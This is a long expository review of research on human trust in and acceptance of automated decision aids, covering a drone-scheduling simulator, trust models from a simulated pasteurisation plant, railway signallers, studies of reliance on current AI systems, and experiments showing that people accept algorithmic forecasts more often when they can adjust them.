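# Trust in automated decision aids, and why people who take part in a decision accept the automated solution

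## Trust, acceptance and the ways a person can take part in an automated decision

An automated decision aid is a system that proposes or ranks solutions for a person who keeps some authority over the decision. Such aids give dispatchers routes and forecasters estimates, for example. The person working with the aid, called the operator, can use, change or refuse what it proposes.

*Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) describes a simulator in which one operator supervises four unmanned vehicles without steering them directly: two search drones, a boat and an armed drone. The vehicles patrol an area of land and water for moving targets, and an automated planner works out which tasks they should do. The planner scores schedules with an objective function, a formula that in its basic version rewards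 high-priority tasks and short switching times. When it finds a schedule that scores at least 5% better than the current one, a button flashes and an alert sounds. The operator can then compare the two schedules and accept the new one, reject it or change it. To change it, the operator drags in a task that the planner left out, and the planner computes another schedule that includes the task if the vehicles are able to do it.

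The 5% is the planner's own prediction, and an operator with targets to identify has little time to check it. Whether the schedule goes into effect depends a good deal on how the operator regards the planner, and may also depend on who made the schedule. Research on decision aids has found that people who take part in a decision accept the automated solution more readily than people who are given a finished one. Three competing explanations are that people value having had a say, that taking part lets them judge how good the solution is, and that their contribution brings the solution closer to what they wanted. A contrary view is that involvement makes people more critical. The dispute matters in practice because an operator who accepts more schedules will also accept more bad ones, unless taking part has improved either the schedules or the operator's judgement of them.

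### Trust, reliance and calibration

Psychologists have variously defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable and a kind of risky behaviour. Lee and See (2004) reviewed these definitions in *Trust in automation* and defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. They borrow a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is the behaviour in this model, or what the operator does with the system, whatever they feel about it. Acceptance is narrower and means adopting a solution that the system has produced. A pilot who leaves the autopilot on relies on it, though there may be no solution to accept.

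Lee and See distinguish attitude from behaviour because trust is only one of several influences on behaviour. Others include workload and self-confidence, the operator's belief in their own ability to do the task without the system. An operator who trusts the planner may still leave its proposal unopened for lack of time. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system.

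The basis of trust matters as well as its amount. Lee and See distinguish three bases. Performance is what the automation does, including its reliability and record. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use fits their intent. A drone operator might trust the planner because its last ten schedules found targets, because they understand how it weighs priority against switching time, or because they know its designers meant it for such missions. Trust with a single basis tends to be volatile. An operator who knows only the planner's record has no other reason to trust it after a bad schedule, while one who understands the method may see that a missing input caused the problem. Much of the evidence for this comes from studies of trust between people, which Lee and See extend to machines.

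Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how well the system performs. Too much trust can lead to over-reliance, or following the system when it is wrong, and too little can lead to under-reliance, or refusing it when it is right. Lee and See give an example of each. An automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* and the crew failed to intervene, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills that Shoshana Zuboff described in 1988, some operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits. The cases clearly show over-reliance and under-reliance, but they are weaker evidence about trust, since a crew may also fail to intervene because it is busy or has no second source of information.

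Trust can also be right on average and still be of little use. Lee and See therefore add resolution, which is how much trust changes with real differences in capability, and specificity, which is how much it attaches to particular functions and moments. The drone planner may route vehicles very well until headquarters changes the mission's priorities, and badly afterwards if its formula still reflects the old ones. An operator whose trust stays the same will tend to follow the planner too little before the change or too much after it.

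For this reason Raees and Papangelis judge reliance case by case. If an aid is right in 90 cases out of 100 and an operator accepts all its advice, the operator gets 90 cases right. A questionnaire might well show trust in line with the aid's record, yet the operator has over-relied ten times and has shown no ability to tell good advice from bad. They conclude that trust scores do not show whether reliance was appropriate. They found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour, but 20 of these used novices, so the measures have had little testing on people who use such systems for a living.

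### Three measures of acceptance

In some experiments, people choose whether to use the aid before they see its solution. In one experiment in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), participants chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's estimate or a human one, which in some cases was their own. *Guidance Source Matters* (2025), a study of guidance for data analysts, lists a related measure called delegation, which is how often people let an AI system make the whole decision.

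Other experiments show a person a proposal and record whether they approve it, which is the drone operator's situation. Simply counting approvals overstates the aid's influence, because some proposals match what the person would have done anyway. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants picked an option before seeing the AI's recommendation; a switch to the recommended option scored 1 and anything else 0. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first, and it calculates separate acceptance rates for correct and incorrect advice, because a high rate is good only when the advice is correct. Where people had given no first answer, the study used a control group without AI to estimate how many would have disagreed.

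For numerical answers researchers use the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person covers in revising:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If an operator expects a search to take 40 minutes, the planner's estimate is 60, and the operator settles on 50, the weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 10 / 20 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it fully. A final estimate of 35 would give −0.25, because the operator moved away from the advice. Logg and colleagues followed the usual practice of trimming such values to the range from 0 to 1, which hides movement away from the advice. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate.

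According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, is the only common measure that extends to numerical estimation. It also allows fine comparisons. Logg and colleagues had 202 people estimate a stranger's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 if they believed it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they believed it came from other people. Earlier studies had found that people typically move 30–35% of the way towards advice, although going halfway would generally make them more accurate when the adviser is one person picked at random. With two advisers, researchers can fit a weight to each. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the fitted weights in final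 forecasts were 0.37 for a company's AI, 0.28 for a personal AI and 0.35 for the forecaster's own first judgement.

These measures can give different results for the same person. Someone who gives every piece of advice a weight of 0.4 gives 0.6 to their own view. If that person has to choose one source for the whole answer, they may well choose themselves every time, and the choice measure will record no acceptance. Logg and colleagues found something similar when their participants favoured algorithms less strongly over their own estimates than over another person's. Logg and colleagues also cite evidence that people hold to an intuition even when they recognise that another judgement is more likely to be correct, so a person can endorse an adviser and still not follow the advice. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that people's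 preference for one source did not predict whether or how they used its advice.

The choice of measure may even explain why some earlier findings conflict. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, start from opposite findings in two kinds of study. For forecasts from a set of cues, people preferred algorithms until they received feedback on outcomes, and then preferred human judgement. For forecasts that extend a time series, the pattern was the opposite. The cue studies had asked people to choose a source, whereas the time-series studies had measured how far they moved towards advice. The tasks also differed, so these findings alone don't show which difference caused the reversal.

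Taking part also makes acceptance harder to measure, because the proposal already includes the operator's contribution. Suppose the operator who starts at 40 minutes corrects an input to a planner that would have given 60 on its own. The planner's figure drops to 50, and the operator adopts it. The weight of advice is 1 when measured against the new proposal, but 0.5, as before, when measured against the original 60. If an experiment shows higher acceptance among people who took part, researchers have to rule out the possibility that the proposal simply moved towards their initial estimates.

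### Before, during and after the solution

An operator can set the planner's aims or its inputs before it starts. Drone operators set an input when they mark a region of the map for searching. In some versions of the simulator, they can also choose which of five aims the planner should favour, such as covering ground, tracking targets or saving fuel. The Playbook system, which Clare and colleagues discuss as a forerunner, offers a more limited choice, with ready-made templates, or "plays", for common tasks.

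During the search, an operator can guide the algorithm or relax one of its constraints to see what becomes possible. In vehicle-routing experiments that Clare and colleagues review, such interventions led to better results, though people varied in what they did and how well it worked.

Once a solution exists, the operator can adjust or veto it. A scheduler for the US Air Force's satellite control network recommended plans even when no plan could satisfy every constraint. The user chose the best one, corrected its mistakes and made room for emergency requests. A veto is the most limited way to take part, since it can stop a solution without contributing to the next one.

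The stages overlap in practice. When the drone operator drags an extra task into a finished schedule, for example, the planner goes back to searching. But the stage at which operators take part still affects what they learn. Someone who adjusts a schedule has to look at it, while someone who only set its aims may approve the result unread. The stage also affects what kind of power they have. Setting inputs gives them process control, or power over how the output is produced, while adjusting or vetoing the output gives them outcome control, or power over the output itself.

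### Levels of automation and the three roles

Engineers had a scale for dividing work between people and computers long before they studied these forms of participation. It goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) presents the ten-level version. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer acts. At level 10 the computer decides and acts alone.

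The drone planner's schedules fit level 5 because the computer proposes them and the operator approves them. They would fit whether the operator had chosen the aims or contributed nothing. The scale mainly describes who has authority over the final decision, and Cummings reports the criticism that it accounts too little for collaboration.

Cummings and Sylvain Bruni developed a taxonomy that splits the decision among three roles. The moderator keeps the process moving and ensures that each phase takes place. The generator develops feasible solutions and begins to evaluate them. The decider makes the final selection and has veto power. Clare's thesis on the drone simulator, *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2010), gives the scale for each role.

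| Level | Moderator and generator | Decider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Human | Human decides; automation has no veto |
| 1 | Shared, more human | Either may decide; only the human has a veto |
| 0 | Shared equally | Either may decide; both have a veto |
| −1 | Shared, more automation | Either may decide; only the automation has a veto |
| −2 | Automation | Automation decides; human has no veto |

Clare rates the fixed-aims version of the drone planner 2 for moderator, −1 for generator and 1 for decider. The moderator rating is 2 because the operator determines when to replan, modify a plan or accept one. The generator role leans towards the automation because the operator can try to insert tasks but cannot change the criteria the planner uses to compare schedules. Clare gives the decider role a 1 because the planner presents a final solution, but the operator makes the choice and the planner has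 no veto. A reader could defend a 2 here, since no new schedule takes effect until the operator accepts it.

The ratings are harder to defend when the operator can choose the planner's aims. Clare moves the decider role to a balanced 0 in this case, because the aims govern which schedule the planner selects as best. But a 0 would give the planner a veto, which it does not have in any version of the simulator. It seems more natural to move the generator role towards the human, because the aims shape the schedules that reach the operator. On that reading, an operator who takes part before or during the search does more of the generator's work and then, as decider, chooses whether to accept the result.

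## How an operator's trust changes the use of automation

An operator is more likely to accept an automated planner's schedule if they trust the planner. The rival accounts of taking part all assume this, but they also allow for other influences. If people who took part accept more schedules, they may have come to trust the planner more, or they may have been busier than the others or less sure that they could plan the mission alone. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know roughly how much trust affects acceptance by itself. Much of the early evidence on trust comes from a simulated orange-juice plant.

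### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley named four ways of dealing with automation. Use is their neutral term for an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. For example, a railway signaller might leave automatic route-setting on through a normal afternoon, but switch it off for a stretch of track where a train has broken down. Both decisions count as use. Misuse is over-reliance, which can take the form of poor monitoring, as on the *Royal Majesty*, or of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking other information. Disuse is under-reliance, as with the paper-mill operators who rejected their automatic controllers.

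Abuse of automation is a fault of designers and managers. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which lays the groundwork for tests of how well people work with AI, describes it as automation imposed without regard to the people affected. Suppose a company buys the drone planner, gives each operator three times as many vehicles and removes the option to change a schedule. The company has abused automation, even if its operators do their best. Abuse can also cause misuse and disuse. Operators with too many vehicles to check may approve whatever the planner proposes, and operators who cannot correct a schedule may reject all of it over one bad task. An investigator who looked only at the operators would probably blame their trust and miss the company's role.

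*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends testing for disuse as well as misuse, because someone who rejects every schedule catches all the planner's errors but also rejects the good schedules. Parasuraman and Riley warned that operators' use of automation is hard to predict because trust, workload and risk interact to influence it, and because people differ widely.

### Faults in a simulated pasteurisation plant

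In an experiment published in 1992, Lee and Moray had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could leave the plant's controllers on automatic or take manual control. The product was orange juice, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023). Each participant completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial. Lee and Moray measured performance as total output divided by total input, so wasted juice lowered the score.

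In some trials, a fault made the plant deliver more or less than the operator had set. Raeth and Reising (1998), who adapted the results for fighter cockpits in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, list the average fault sizes as 15, 20, 30 and 35%. With a 30% fault, an operator who set a value of 14 would get about 9.8 or 18.2. The error also varied at random, so no single correction would have cancelled it. Some faults were brief and others continued, but both kinds affected trust over several trials.

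Lee and Moray described these changes with an equation. With two of the coefficients multiplied out, the version in Raeth and Reising is:

T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1)

T(t) is trust after the current trial and T(t−1) is trust after the previous one. P is performance, from 0 to 100. F is the size of the fault, coded 0 for no fault and from 1 for the smallest to 4 for the largest. The full model also has a random term for everything else that affects trust.

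Suppose the plant has been running without faults at a performance of 80. Trust settles at (0.062 − 0.013) × 80 / (1 − 0.570), or about 9.1. A 30% fault, coded 3, then lasts for one trial, and the operator keeps performance at 80. Trust drops by 0.740 × 3 = 2.22 points, to 6.9. On the next trial, 57% of that loss (1.27 points) carries over, but the term for the previous fault adds back 0.296 × 3 = 0.89 points, so trust is only 0.38 points below its starting level. The gap then shrinks by 43% with each trial. The table compares this with a fault of the same size that continues.

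| Trial | Trust, fault lasts one trial | Trust, fault continues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| First trial with the fault | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Second | 8.7 | 6.5 |
| Third | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Fourth | 9.0 | 6.2 |
| Eventually | 9.1 | 6.0 |

The equation does not match everything that happened in the plant. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, reports that trust was lowest when a fault began and that operators could regain some of it while the fault continued. The equation allows this only if performance improves, perhaps because the operator learns to work around the fault. It also implies that trust recovers completely once the fault is over, but in Jieun Lee's account it did not. Some later studies found full recovery. In an automated-driving experiment by Kraus and colleagues (2019), which she also reviews, a request to take over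 the wheel reduced trust only briefly, and trust kept rising as people drove without further errors.

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues criticise the model for adding up its terms without explaining or testing why trust should work that way. They also doubt that it applies outside the original experiment, because it needs measures of faults and performance like those from the plant. There is some support for the model's use of only recent trials, since Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding earlier ones did not improve the fit. Older events still have some effect in the equation because they influenced the previous trust rating.

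In 1996, Muir and Moray reported two more experiments with a simulated plant. Participants' trust correlated highly with their use of the automation, and they took manual control of whatever they distrusted. They also monitored automation less when they trusted it. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. For example, participants who distrusted the way a pump worked also distrusted the readings on its display. If this pattern holds for drones, an operator who caught the planner choosing a bad route might also doubt its choice of tasks, but would keep trusting the separate software that flies the vehicles.

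Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. Muir and Moray found that trust depended first on faith in the machine, then on its dependability and lastly on its predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) followed the same procedure in *Revisiting human-machine trust* and found that faith was not the best predictor of trust. Jieun Lee's thesis, which includes a replication with 12 students, found that dependability was generally the best predictor throughout. In her plant experiments, faults had a relatively small effect on trust, though trust recovered after error-free running.

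### Trust minus self-confidence

An operator who doubts an automatic pump may still use it if they have even less faith in their own manual control. In a 1994 paper, Lee and Moray found that operators tended to use automatic control when their trust in it was higher than their self-confidence, and manual control when it was lower.

Suppose an operator rates their trust in a pump's automatic controller at 6 out of 10 throughout a week. On Monday they are new to the plant and rate their self-confidence at 4, which is lower than their trust, so they leave the pump on automatic. By Thursday they have practised and their self-confidence is 8, which is higher than their trust, so they run the pump by hand. On Friday two other parts of the plant need attention at once, their self-confidence falls to 5, and they go back to automatic control. Someone who recorded only their use of the pump might conclude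 that they had lost trust in the controller on Thursday and regained it on Friday, although their trust stayed at 6.

John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, tested the idea on the plant's three automatic controllers. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and individual biases explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used them. Another experiment produced similar results with different faults. These figures are high, but they don't measure the effect of trust alone, because some of the variance comes from the biases, which matched operators' general attitudes towards automation. A person who likes manual control will use it more than someone else with the same level of trust.

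Use may also lag behind the difference. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe a model by Gao and Lee (2006) in which the preference for automatic control changes gradually:

P(n) = (1 − s) P(n−1) + s × d + random noise

P(n) is now the current preference, and positive values favour automatic control. The new input is d, and s sets how quickly preference responds to it. In this example, d is trust minus self-confidence, s is 0.25, and the operator's preference on Monday is +2. When practice changes d to −2, preference falls to 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.0 at the next step, then to 0.25 and then to −0.31. The operator switches to manual control only at the third step, even though their self-confidence was already higher than their trust at the first.

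The idea also explains why people sometimes use automation they know is unreliable. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, cite plant experiments in which participants turned to automatic control during faults because they could not manage the plant by hand. In an experiment by Victor Riley that Raeth and Reising describe, danger did not affect trust until the automation had failed twice. Riley also suggested to them that operators switch automation off quickly after a failure and turn it back on more slowly once it recovers. This can happen even if trust and self-confidence rise as fast as they fall, because an operator who can do the task by hand must respond immediately to a failure but not to a recovery.

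Taking part in a decision could therefore affect acceptance by changing either operators' trust in the automation or their confidence in themselves. An operator who adjusts schedules may come to trust the planner more, which would increase acceptance. They may also become better at planning and more confident that they could do without the planner. If their self-confidence rises more than their trust, acceptance will fall.

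### Why one visible error costs so much trust

In Muir and Moray's experiments, any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. In their trust equation, a harmless 30% fault lowers trust by 2.22 points, roughly as much as a 36-point fall in performance on the same trial, at 0.062 points of trust per point of performance. The comparison is approximate because the fault codes are labels for unevenly spaced sizes. The equation also subtracts the same 0.74 points for every step up the fault scale, whereas Balfe and colleagues note evidence that operators become less sensitive as errors grow.

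Expectations are one likely reason. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues argued in 2002 that people who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it when it makes mistakes, as Jieun Lee explains in her thesis. These people learn more from an error than from a correct result, because only the error contradicts what they believed. In a study by Merritt and Ilgen (2008), which Balfe and colleagues cite, the people most inclined to trust automation lost the most trust when it failed. Dzindolet's group and others found that explaining why an aid might make mistakes can maintain trust and use. An operator who knows that the drone planner misjudges fuel use in strong winds can treat such an error as a familiar limitation. However, the same explanation could also keep people using an aid they should stop using.

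In a 2006 experiment by Madhavan and colleagues, cited by Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, failures on tasks that seemed easy damaged trust more than failures on difficult ones. Failure on an easy task is a poor guide to a machine's ability on harder ones, although it is often a reasonable guide to a person's, since someone who cannot do the easy part of a job probably cannot do the hard part either. The drone planner may schedule four vehicles better than any person and still leave out an obvious target because headquarters never entered it. Easy errors are also the ones that operators can spot. A planner may make most of its mistakes on hard problems, where nobody notices them, so the errors that an operator sees are an unrepresentative sample.

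A large loss of trust can be reasonable. A pump that delivers 30% too little today without harming output may well harm it tomorrow, so it is sensible for an operator to start watching it closely. The loss becomes harmful when the operator takes over and does worse by hand. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm that outperforms the alternative. Researchers can identify it only by comparing the algorithm with whatever replaces it, since a fall in trust ratings doesn't show which performs better.

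### Railway signallers at work

Participants in laboratory studies are usually new to the system and can often only switch it on or off. Balfe and colleagues wanted to know whether the same results held for people who had worked with automation for years. They studied signallers who use Automatic Route Setting, which sets routes for trains on parts of the UK railway. It works from the timetable and prioritises trains when some are late, but it does not show which route it will set next. Signallers rarely turn it off completely. More often they set a route before the system can, or disable it over one section of track.

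The researchers observed 21 signallers at eight workstations in four signalling centres, all of whom had used the system for at least five years. An observer recorded the signaller's activity every five seconds in 24 sessions of 90 minutes each. On average, signallers spent 48% of the time monitoring and 9% intervening, but the time spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19%. Signallers on the same workstation, observed at the same time of day with almost identical traffic, also behaved quite differently. After the observation, each signaller rated 19 statements about the system, such as "I understand how ARS works".

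Balfe and colleagues then compared the eight signallers who intervened least with the five who intervened most, relative to others on the same workstation. Those who intervened less reported more trust in the system. They were also more likely to agree that it gave information about its intentions, that they could rely on it, and that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. Those who intervened more were more likely to call it unpredictable. The two groups did not differ in how they rated its competence. The researchers concluded that understanding and feedback may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical systems, and that trust at work may differ fundamentally from trust in the laboratory.

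This conclusion is too strong for the evidence. All the signallers worked with the same system and agreed that it performed well in normal conditions and badly in disrupted ones. Because they agreed, their views of its competence could not distinguish those who intervened often from those who seldom did, even if competence matters a great deal. The plant experiments varied how well the automation worked, which the signalling study could not do. Both sets of results would make sense if reliability determines whether people keep automation running at all, while understanding affects how often they correct it.

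Some of the differences between the groups may also be due to chance. The questionnaire had 19 statements, and the researchers compared the groups on monitoring, intervention and time not spent on signalling, so there were about 57 possible differences. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about three significant ones. The study found nine, which suggests that some are real, but not which ones. It is also unclear what caused what. Signallers who do not understand the system may intervene because they cannot predict it, but frequent intervention might also give them fewer chances to see what it would have done. One signaller, observed twice on the same workstation with trains running smoothly, intervened much more on one day than on the other, which a stable level of trust would not explain.

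Balfe and colleagues call the signallers' interventions disuse. That term is correct only if the system would have made good decisions without the interventions, and the study did not measure whether they reduced delays. Most signallers considered the system less competent than themselves, and their overall trust in it was neutral. Only one chose not to use it. The others left it running and intervened when they thought it necessary, which may be a sign that their trust was well calibrated. The same people might have looked much less consistent in a plant where they could choose only between manual and automatic control.

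The signallers also differed from laboratory participants in how they monitored. John Lee found that operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it, in line with Muir and Moray's results. But the signallers who monitored most did not differ from those who monitored least on any statement about trust. Even signallers who spent a lot of time on other things never left their workstations for as long as three minutes. Signallers may keep up a certain level of monitoring whatever they think of the system, because it is part of their job.

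Understanding gained over five years is also different from an explanation on a screen. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether right or wrong. People were no more accurate with the explanations than with just the AI's answer and its confidence. If understanding helps signallers, that is probably because they have seen where the system goes wrong.

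### Stated trust and reliance on current AI systems

Studies of current AI systems find a moderate link between how much people say they trust a system and what they do. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants checked factual claims with the help of an AI that gave advice and explanations alongside the underlying evidence. Their trust in the AI correlated with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), so trust can account for 18% of the variation. People who trusted the AI more also tended to use the evidence less (r = −0.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same figures but renames the trust score "subjective reliance". The correlation is interesting because it links an attitude to a behaviour, and the new name blurs that distinction.

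The link between trust and dependence may usually be weaker than this. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. In experiments that made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as people's dependence on it. A developer who improves an aid may therefore see a large gain in a satisfaction survey but a much smaller change in how people work.

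*Adjust for Trust* (2025) found much higher correlations, between 0.80 and 0.95, between trust and the acceptance of AI advice. Much of the difference probably arises because the study grouped interactions by the user's last trust rating and then correlated the ratings with the average acceptance in each group. Suppose people make 100 decisions at each of three levels of trust, and accept the advice in 40, 50 and 60 of them. The averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation with trust is 1, but the correlation across the 300 separate decisions is only 0.16. Averaging shows the general trend but hides how often individual decisions depart from it.

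In *Adjust for Trust*, over-reliance increased with trust (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78 across groups), and under-reliance was greatest when trust was low (−0.74 to −0.90). Raising everyone's trust would therefore probably reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance.

A study's result may also depend on which trust questionnaire it used. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* compared two scales for trust in automation and found that they were only weakly related. Other studies measure only what people intend to do. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-question trust scale that predicts the intention to rely on a system. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) also measured intended reliance when comparing a chat assistant with a dashboard for industrial tasks. Its researchers did not predict which would encourage more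 reliance, because the assistant may save effort but make the basis of its answers harder to inspect.

The much better predictions from the pasteurisation plant are compatible with these weak correlations. John Lee followed operators over many trials and took account of their self-confidence and biases, while *Show me the evidence* compared one person with another. People use rating scales differently, and someone who rates their trust at 6 may rely on an aid more than someone who rates it at 8 but is confident of managing alone. A fall from 8 to 5 in one person's ratings is probably a better guide to what that person will do next than a difference between two people's ratings.

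Even when people's reliance changes with experience, it may not follow the quality of the advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for a particular answer. In the earlier conversations, the assistant had been consistently right for some participants and consistently wrong for others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. The researchers describe these results in terms of trust, but the percentages measure reliance.

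Participants in these experiments relied heavily on the assistant from the start, and relied on it less only when they had evidence that it was wrong. This is similar to Dzindolet's prediction that people expect a machine to be right and mainly notice its failures. In a direct comparison that included feedback, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

People can learn how accurate a system is without being told the right answer if they already know it. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) had 30 people use three music recommenders, which predicted whether the listener would like each song and were correct 80%, 50% or 20% of the time. Listeners could check each prediction against their own taste, and their trust ratings reflected the recommenders' accuracy within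 the first ten songs. The effect on behaviour was smaller and less consistent. People rated the same songs slightly lower when the most accurate recommender had predicted they would dislike them than when the least accurate one had, but predictions of liking showed no such difference.

An operator of a drone planner is often in a worse position than these listeners, because they see only how the schedule they use turns out, not how the alternative would have. Their reliance may still change with repeated use, but Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They recommend starting and withdrawing the assistance at different times for different people, so that researchers can separate the effect of a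 first encounter from the effect of getting used to the system.

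## The view that people accept a solution they had some say in

One explanation for why people accept automated solutions they helped make is that they want some influence over a result they will answer for. An operator who approves a drone schedule, for example, may later have to explain why the vehicles missed a target. On this view, a little influence is enough to get people to use a machine they would otherwise refuse, so an operator who can move one task may approve the rest of the schedule unchanged.

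On this view, an operator who had some say in a plan can accept it without trusting the automated planner any more than before, or feeling any less able to plan the mission alone. Having a say is a separate reason to accept, so it might explain choices that trust and self-confidence do not. Experiments on algorithm aversion have found many such choices.

### Algorithm aversion

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the main task, participants played an admissions officer and predicted real business students' percentile ranks in their class from facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. First, some participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw how they had done, some saw only the model's results, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose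 whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the student's actual rank.

The model was clearly more accurate than the participants. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the students' results, against 0.16 for theirs. In a second task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.69. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This held even for those who saw both sets of results, although 83% of them had seen the model do better. Seeing a person's errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose the person.

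In the first experiment, the control group's average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5, while people who had seen only the model's results rated their confidence in it at 2.49. This second group was about as confident in their own forecasts, at 2.60. If people simply compare their trust in a machine with their self-confidence, as Lee and Moray's work suggests, this group should have split roughly evenly between the two. But across the experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

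A wish to stay in control would explain why participants broke the tie in their own favour, but it can't explain all the results of these experiments. In one experiment, people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's, and had no influence over either. Seeing the model's results still made them less likely to choose it. But participants chose the model more often over a stranger's forecasts than over their own. This comparison is between separate experiments, so it is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people dislike both a machine's errors and giving up their own judgement.

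Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) offer a different reason why people dislike machine errors. In seven studies, they found that people avoided algorithmic advice partly because they assumed, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes. Pointing out an algorithm's ability to learn reduced this aversion. If this is right, people may like being able to change a forecast because it lets them do the learning they think the machine cannot.

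### Forecasts that people could adjust

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could correct it. Participants used nine facts about each of 20 high-school students to predict the students' percentile scores on a standardised maths test. They learned that a model built on data from thousands of students used the same facts and was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They received $5 if the average error of the forecasts they used was 5 percentiles or less, and $1 less for each further 5 percentiles, so an average error above 25 earned nothing.

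The first experiment had 288 participants. One group had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unchanged forecasts, and 32% chose the model. In a second group, anyone who chose the model could move each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 76% chose it. In a third, anyone who chose the model could change 10 of its 20 forecasts by any amount, and 73% chose it. These three groups chose before seeing any of the model's forecasts. A fourth group made no such choice and received the forecasts to use as they liked.

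When participants who chose the model could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, they adjusted them by 4.7 on average. They therefore still accepted most of what the model proposed.

The second experiment also tested smaller allowances, with 816 participants recruited online and a top bonus of 50 cents. Of those offered the fixed model, 47% chose it, compared with 71% of those allowed to adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% of those allowed 5, and 68% of those allowed 2. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people want some control over the outcome but do not particularly want more of it. The effect was larger in the laboratory, where an allowance of 10 percentiles raised the share by 44 points, than online, where it raised the share by 24 points.

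The groups in these two experiments hardly differed in their reported confidence in the model or in themselves. The researchers asked about confidence only after the forecasting, so any difference when participants made their choice might have faded by then. Still, the result is what one would expect if control increases acceptance without increasing trust.

The effect also occurs when the adviser is a person. In a further experiment with 2,014 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered either a model's forecasts or another person's. Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the model from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the other person's forecasts from 21% to 41%. The option to adjust therefore does more than reduce a specific dislike of algorithms, though the model remained more popular.

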